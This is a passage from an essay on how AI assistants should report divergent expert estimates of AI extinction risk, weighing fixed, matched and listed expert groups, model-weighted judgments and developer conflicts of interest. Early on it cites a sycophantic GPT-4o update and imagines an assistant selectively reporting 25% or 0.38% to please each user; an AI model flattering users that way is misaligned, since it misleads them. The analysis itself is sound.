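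A model might not follow a written rule either. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' own specifications, found significant gaps. One example is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI's rules prohibit. A sycophantic assistant could accurately report the safety leaders' 25% to a frightened user and the superforecasters' 0.38% to a dismissive one, without telling either user about the other figure.

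Researchers would need a different study from *SpecEval* to measure which experts assistants cite on AI risk. They could ask several assistants the same question a hundred times each, mention in half of the prompts that the user is worried, and count how often each group appears in the answers.

### Fixed groups, matched groups and lists

The simplest policy is to count the same kind of expert every time, such as people who publish at the leading conferences in a field. Users would then know what "experts think" means, and the developer couldn't switch groups when it disliked a result. But an assistant that always counted machine-learning researchers as the experts on AI would report their opinion on whether beginners can make a virus, and most of them know little about viruses. A defender could compare this policy to the official unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have given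 up looking for work but is useful because it is measured the same way each month. This is a good defence for reporting trends, but it is less convincing for a person who asks one question and wants the best available answer.

An assistant could instead match the group to the question, citing evaluators on whether models hide what they are doing and intelligence analysts on whether terrorists want to start a pandemic. Matching doesn't guarantee accuracy, since virologists made the worst predictions about the 2025 laboratory trial. A bigger problem is that no group matches the question of how likely extinction is overall. To choose one, the assistant would have to decide whether extinction is mainly a question about AI, forecasting or how institutions behave, which is much of what the groups disagree about. Still, many questions are narrower, and for the overall chance the assistant can say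 that no single field covers it.

An assistant can avoid choosing one group by listing the medians of 0.38%, 3%, 5% and 25%, and saying whose each one is and what it covers. But the list still weights the groups, because it gives 59 people at an invitation-only summit as much space as 1,321 researchers. Readers can also take whichever number they like best, and the developer decides which groups to include. Without the superforecasters, for example, the list would start at 3%.

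A rule for which groups to include would limit that control. Suppose the assistant lists every group of at least 25 people who have given a probability of extinction in a published survey since 2022. All four groups qualify, but so does the audience at Nate Soares's book talk at Harvard, whose median answer was about 50%. Excluding that audience requires a definition of expertise, so the assistant still faces a smaller version of the original problem. The rule would also leave out the staff of the leading AI companies, because nobody has surveyed a representative sample of them.

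I think the complaint that readers will pick their favourite number is the weakest of these objections.

 A reader who sees four figures at least knows that the experts disagree, which a reader who sees one figure doesn't.

### Letting the assistant weigh the experts

The most ambitious policy is for the assistant to decide how much weight to give each group's opinion. Small differences in judgment would then change its estimate a lot. An assistant that gave the superforecasters 70% of the weight and the other three groups 10% each would report 0.7 × 0.38 + 0.1 × (3 + 5 + 25), or about 3.6%. If it gave the 70% to the specialists instead, it would report about 18%.

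*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models can make such judgments well. It tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, four to each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

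Scores from other researchers agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, or on about 55 of the 92 pairs, where guessing would get 46. Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The margin of error for each model is about ten points, so the test can't rank the models reliably, but it does show that the best model agreed less often than the researchers did.

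Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. An assistant with the same weakness might give more weight to whichever group of experts came first.

As commenters on *TASTE* pointed out, the researchers had a discussion stage and the models didn't, so the comparison wasn't entirely fair. Before that stage, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Judging a research proposal also differs from judging whether a forecaster's 0.38% is more credible than a specialist's 25%, so the study is only indirect evidence about this policy.

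The labels raise a further problem because all ten researchers came from a safety research centre or a safety fellowship, and Baig and colleagues warn that their views may not represent the field. A model that scored 77% would have learned to agree with AI-risk specialists. A developer that took a high score as proof that its assistant could weigh experts impartially would have chosen those specialists as its reference group without noticing. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether models can anticipate which research a scientific community will pursue, similarly warns that matching a community's choices does not by itself show quality.

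Models do better in some other tests. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), two human experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56 (1 would be perfect agreement). The scores from the three best model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. The comparison slightly favors the models, because an average of two people's scores is less erratic than one person's and so easier to match.

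In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models approved about 65% of the research proposals that experts had judged unsound. With more aggressive prompts, the models caught about 85% of the unsound proposals, but their overall performance improved much less, presumably because they also rejected more good ones. A developer could therefore make its assistant far harsher on speculative arguments about AI by rewording a few instructions, and users would see the assistant's verdict but not those instructions.

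Training can change a model's judgment even more. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes a test in which models sorted ideas for management research into four levels of quality. Leading models chose the right level 31% of the time, panels of journal editors 42%, and the best model trained on journals' past publication decisions 59%. The same method might produce an assistant that thinks like a superforecaster or a safety researcher, depending on whose decisions the developer used.

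Defenders of this policy can fairly say that judgment is unavoidable, since somebody has to decide who belongs on even a list, and that an assistant should use its judgment when one side has nearly all the evidence. But neither point justifies a hidden 70% weight on a question with such thin evidence. If a user asks for the assistant's own estimate, it can give one as long as it states the weights and doesn't call the result "what experts think".

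### What a justification would have to pass

A developer that prefers one group needs to show that it didn't choose that group because of the answers it gives. Committing to a rule for choosing the group before seeing the results would help. It is too late to do this for the surveys from 2022 to 2026 whose results are already known, but developers can still do it for future ones. AI Impacts' 2024 results still seem to be unpublished, so a developer could announce now whether its assistant will use them.

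The commitment would mean little if the company could quietly drop it. Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic doesn't say who is in charge of changing the document or who has to approve a change. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, so outsiders can at least see when a rule changed.

The rule should also be public, so that critics can apply it and check that the assistant follows it. A developer could also ask people outside the company what the rule should be. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, compared their views with the Model Spec, and changed the Spec in some of the places where the two differed. A similar survey about experts should describe the candidate rules without revealing what each one implies for AI risk. Otherwise people who fear AI would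 probably choose the rule that produces the highest estimate of risk.

A developer can also catch a convenient choice by trying the rule on other subjects. "Count the people who specialise in the question" works well for climate change, but it would make an assistant tell users that most experts believe in God. "Count the wider field" gives a reasonable answer on climate, and on AI it gives the researchers' 5%. A developer could also count specialists only on questions where observations can correct them. Climate scientists would then get extra weight on warming, and evaluators on whether models deceive people, but the safety leaders would get none on the chance of extinction.

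Passing this test doesn't prove that a rule is right. On religion, many people would say that the only acceptable answer is to describe the main positions without tallying anyone's views. If they think so because no observation could settle the matter, they have a reason to treat the chance of extinction the same way and report the arguments without a headline figure.

### Who gains from a high or a low figure

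The hardest test is whether the developer would keep its rule if the rule began to hurt the business. This is hard to judge because an AI company can gain from either a high or a low estimate of the risk. A high estimate impresses investors and strengthens the case for safety regulations that a large company can afford more easily than its smaller rivals. A low estimate reassures customers and weakens the case for making the company delay its next model or pay for accidents.

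The same company might prefer a figure of 25% while asking a government to restrain its competitors, and 0.38% while that government considers a pause. An outsider therefore can't detect self-interest just from whether an assistant's figure is high or low. Changes over time are more revealing. If an assistant cited AI researchers for two years and switched to superforecasters in the month that a legislature debated an approval rule, the developer would have to explain why.

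Anthropic has partly addressed this problem by telling Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when informing or advising people, except that Claude should consider the legal, financial and reputational harm its own behaviour could cause the company. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* quotes the concern that the constitution avoids hard questions about conflicts between Claude's loyalty to Anthropic and its commitment to trustworthy information, for example when a researcher is examining Anthropic critically. Questions about AI risk create the same conflict less obviously, because the user may not realise that Anthropic has a stake in the answer.

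Before adopting a rule for choosing a group, a developer could have its staff imagine that the group's next median is ten times higher, then ten times lower, and write down whether they would still use that group in each case. They could also ask whether they would accept the rule if a competitor's assistant used it.

Reporting group by group is most likely to pass all these tests, because the developer can publish the list in advance and a surprising result changes only one line. A fixed group can also pass if the developer chooses it for reasons that work in other fields. Matching the group to the question passes where the match is obvious. The assistant's private weighting does worst, since the weights may exist nowhere outside the model and could change whenever the developer retrains it.

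### One sentence, please

A user might ask, "In one sentence, what do experts think is the chance that AI wipes us out?" An assistant could answer, "Forecasters with strong track records typically say well under 1%, AI researchers about 5% and AI safety leaders about 25%, though the last two figures also cover permanent loss of control."

That is short enough for most purposes, but it omits the existential risk tournament's AI experts, the survey dates, the recruitment methods and the limits of the forecasters' records. Omitting the tournament's experts matters little because their 3% is close to the researchers' figure. Small wording choices can also introduce bias. "Only 0.38%" and "as high as 25%" are both accurate, and a developer could check whether its assistant says "only" more often than "as high as".

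If the user insists on a single number, the assistant has to choose. The 5% comes from by far the largest sample, but the user asked about being wiped out, and of the four groups only the tournament's participants estimated extinction alone, which favours 0.38% or 3%. Both criteria are reasonable, and the question doesn't settle which matters more. The assistant can name the group, as in "about 5%, according to AI researchers surveyed in 2023, counting permanent loss of control", and add that other groups differ widely. If there is no room for that, it would do better to say that experts disagree too much for one number to be useful.

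### A briefing for a legislator

An AI assistant helping a legislator has space to include the whole table, with each survey's wording, date and recruitment method, and to warn that nobody has surveyed company staff properly. It can also match experts to the parts of a bill, citing evaluators on whether tests reveal dangerous abilities and regulators on whether an agency could run those tests.

Most usefully, the briefing can show whether the choice of group affects the decision. Suppose a rule would remove one hundredth of the risk, and the legislator thinks it is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. (Both numbers are invented, and the example ignores the differences in what the groups estimated.)

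| Whose median the legislator uses | Estimated risk | Reduction in percentage points | Worth the cost? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.0038 | No |
| Tournament's AI experts | 3% | 0.03 | Yes |
| AI researchers | 5% | 0.05 | Yes |
| AI-risk specialists | 25% | 0.25 | Yes |

The legislator now knows that the decision depends on whether to trust the superforecasters, and can focus on that question instead of ranking all four groups. If a cut of 0.003 points were enough to justify the rule's cost, the rule would be worthwhile in every row, and the dispute about experts wouldn't matter for this vote.

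A person should check such a briefing before anyone relies on it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees, on tasks drawn from the group's work. If a model copied the right percentage but dropped "or permanent disempowerment", a busy legislator could easily miss the error.

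### "Should we pause AI?"

A survey of experts cannot settle whether to pause frontier AI development, because the answer depends on disputed facts and on a judgment about how much risk is worth accepting. An assistant could reply that more than half of AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Many users would take that to mean that experts support a pause, although slowing development is different from pausing it and the researchers have no special authority on how much risk to accept.

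Declining to answer also has drawbacks. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", and a developer could cite a similar principle to justify treating a pause in AI development as a matter of opinion. But parts of the question are factual, such as whether inspectors could detect a secret training run. An assistant that called the whole subject a matter of opinion would withhold useful information. Its silence might also benefit its developer, since companies will continue developing AI unless somebody stops them.

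A better reply would first ask who "we" are, because one company stopping alone is very different from a pause that the United States and China both verify. It could then explain that the case for a pause is stronger if the risk is high, if other developers would stop too, and if safety research would make good use of the time. The case is weaker if a pause would delay important medical treatments or leave the least careful developer in the lead. For each point, the assistant can say who knows most about it and how much they agree.

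Some users will still want a yes or no. The assistant can ask how much risk they would accept for faster progress and base its answer on that, so that it applies their values and not its developer's. It would still need an estimate of the risk, so it should say whose estimate it used and whether another group's would reverse the answer.
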